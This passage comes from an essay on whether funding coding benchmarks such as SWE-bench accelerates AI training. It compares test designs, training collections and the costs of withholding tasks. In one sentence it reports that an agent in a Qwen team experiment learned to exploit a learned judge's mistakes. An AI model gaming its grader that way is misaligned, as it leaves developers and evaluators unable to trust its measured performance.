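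N × (1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸)

for groups of eight attempts. Suppose the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A collection of 4,500 tasks then yields about 36 useful groups per pass. A test with ten tasks yields 0.08, or one useful group in about every 12 passes.

More tasks also provide more successful attempts for models to imitate. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a model whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.0% to 64.0% after training with Scale-SWE, a large collection of tasks based on real pull requests.

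The fourth condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the successes can come from other models. SWE-Gym's student models, for example, learned from GPT-4o and Claude. It also matters whether partial success earns a reward. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on rebuilding whole programs, and none fully solved any task, so a reward for complete success would always have been zero. But the best model passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks, so a reward for partial success would have given it something to learn from.

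Developers can also train on easier tasks first. When Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's model to restore missing features, it also became much better at ProgramBench. A test that no model can pass today may therefore offer little protection against training, because models can learn the necessary skills from easier tasks.

### A component skill and a human-judged task

HumanEval tests a component skill, writing a short Python function. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whole tasks. It gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. The table compares these two tests and SWE-bench on the four conditions.

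| Condition | HumanEval | SWE-bench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can mark the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cheap resets | Yes, with little more than Python installed | Yes, once someone has installed the project | Mostly, since the instructions and files can be copied |
| Many similar tasks | Yes, programming exercises | Yes, public pull requests | Many exist, but clients own most of them |
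| Some attempts succeed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

HumanEval meets the conditions for becoming a training target more easily than SWE-bench does, so testing a component skill instead of whole tasks would not have protected the test. HumanEval itself has too few problems for much training, but the similar APPS collection has thousands more. By October 2024, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was solving 92% of HumanEval, so a strong model had little left to learn from problems of that kind.

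The Remote Labor Index is harder to train on, mainly because people have to judge the work. A developer could train a model to imitate their judgements, but an agent might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as one did in the Qwen team's web-page experiment. Finished freelance projects are also harder to obtain than public code, though a company could commission its own.

A low success rate no longer protects the index from becoming a training target. At first, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The scores alone do not show whether any developer trained on similar projects, but they do show that results can improve rapidly even on a test that is difficult to train on directly. Scores on a useful test should rise if models are getting better at the work.

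The comparison suggests that human judgement and scarce material do more than large tasks to keep a test from becoming a training target. ProgramBench requires an entire program, but the result can be marked by software. Judging whether a paragraph is clear is a much smaller task, but it usually takes a person or a model trained to imitate one.

The size of the task affects what a model learns from training. A model trained on short exercises may learn little beyond them, while training on repository tasks has also improved command-line work and the building of whole programs. This helps a funder who wants scores to remain meaningful, because a developer who trains for the test also produces a more useful agent. But if the funder is worried about speeding up AI, it makes a whole-task test with automatic marking more dangerous than a narrow one.

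### Whether others would have built the training sets anyway

There is good evidence that SWE-bench influenced later training collections. SWE-Gym reused its scripts, and Pan and colleagues thank two of SWE-bench's creators, John Yang and Ofir Press, for advice, and Yang for help reproducing the benchmark's data analysis. SWE-smith came from the benchmark's own team, who wanted open models to catch up with closed ones. Researchers also used Verified to show that training on most of the early collections worked. A well-known score gave them a reason to build training tasks and a way to compare the results.

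Yet the main ingredients existed without SWE-bench. GitHub already held millions of public changes, many of them with tests, and companies had strong commercial reasons to build better coding agents. Researchers were already using tests to check code written by models. In 2022, Haluptzok and colleagues had a language model write programming puzzles and train on the solutions a computer had verified. Yang and colleagues describe SWE-smith as applying this idea to whole repositories. R2E, the predecessor of R2E-Gym, turned repositories into environments in which a model completed functions, so it did not need issue reports, and CodeMidas later needed only source code.

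These alternatives would probably have worked, but perhaps less well at first. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports that a model trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than one trained on SWE-Gym, even though SWE-smith has many more tasks, and concludes that real tasks are better training material than artificial ones. The SWE-smith paper, however, reports that its model, trained on about 500 successful trajectories, scored 28.2% on Verified, roughly eight points more than SWE-Gym's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated most of SWE-smith's trajectories, while GPT-4o generated most of SWE-Gym's, so the choice of teacher model may explain the difference. Neither result suggests that training would have been impossible without real issues.

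SWE-bench therefore probably affected the form and timing of this training more than whether it happened. Its shared format let separate groups reuse each other's tasks and agent software, which may have saved months. No one can observe what would have happened without it, and the leading companies have published too little about their training environments to show whether they followed SWE-bench or had started earlier.

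The Princeton grant must have had even less influence, because SWE-bench was public and widely used before the money arrived. The Berkeley grant is more closely connected to training, but other groups, such as the one behind SWE-smith, were building similar collections at the same time.

The reply to the critic of the grants contains a similar argument, that funding this benchmark does little to speed up AI if researchers would otherwise have aimed at another one. But the public might also have learned much of the same from that other benchmark. A funder who discounts the harm on these grounds should also discount the benefit, unless the new benchmark measures something that no likely substitute would.

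### Protective measures and their costs

In the slides *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, from Open Philanthropy's webinar about the call, the presenter suggested that not releasing a benchmark can sometimes reduce the risk of acceleration. For most benchmarks, the presenter still expected the benefits to outweigh this risk.

Test builders can keep back the tasks, the underlying code or the tools they used to make them. Each choice protects something different.

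| What the builders withhold | What this helps prevent | What remains possible | Main cost to open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the tasks | Training on those tasks | Training on similar tasks | Outsiders cannot check the hidden tasks for faults |
| The underlying code, by using private projects | Memory and lookup of published fixes | Training on public code in the same format | Few tasks, and little independent checking |
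| The construction tools | Quick copying of the method | Rebuilding the tools from a description | Others cannot easily repeat, extend or repair the test |

Holding back tasks, as Scale AI does in SWE-Bench Pro, helps protect a score, but a developer can still train on thousands of other tasks in the same format. If the model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer may also receive the text of the hidden tasks each time someone runs the test.

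Private code protects better against remembered fixes, but it is expensive to license, and a test as small as Real-SWE can give unstable rankings. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If all the tasks in Verified and Pro had been private, users might have kept counting correct solutions as failures.

Withholding the construction tools is the measure aimed most directly at slowing training, but it would probably have achieved little here. SWE-bench's procedure takes only a page or so to describe, and an experienced programmer could rewrite the scripts that collect pull requests. Installing the projects was the slow part, and SWE-Gym's builders had to do that themselves anyway. Later groups replaced much of the original procedure with language models.

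SWE-bench Multilingual and Nebius's monthly tests on fresh tasks both use SWE-bench's general method. If the SWE-bench team had kept its tools and methods secret, both projects would have been harder, and researchers would have had fewer ways to notice that scores on SWE-bench Verified were unreliable.

Secrecy also conflicts with the purpose of Open Philanthropy's call, which was to help people with very different expectations about AI reach agreement. A high score on tasks that nobody outside a company or a funded team may inspect gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind. One compromise would be to publish the method and a sample of tasks, let independent auditors examine the rest, and release the hidden tasks once they are no longer in use. This would preserve much of the public scrutiny while protecting the current score, but developers could still build similar tasks from the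 sample.

Funders can also pay for evidence that does not come from a benchmark. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast, that benchmark scores always level off near the top, and that benchmarks consistently overestimate real-world performance because their tasks are clean and contained. By early 2025, the funder was already asking for harder tests. One reason, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, was that scores on some existing tests were at or near the maximum.

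Cotra favoured measuring how much AI speeds up real work. METR had done this in a randomised trial, in which software developers completed some of their ordinary tasks with AI and others without it. AI slowed them down, though Cotra did not expect this to remain true. A trial of this kind would make a poor training environment, because every result takes hours of a person's time and the person can't attempt the same task afresh. This also makes such trials slow and expensive to run. Alongside the call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for trials, surveys and other kinds of evidence, but according to Cotra it received far fewer applications for these than for benchmarks.
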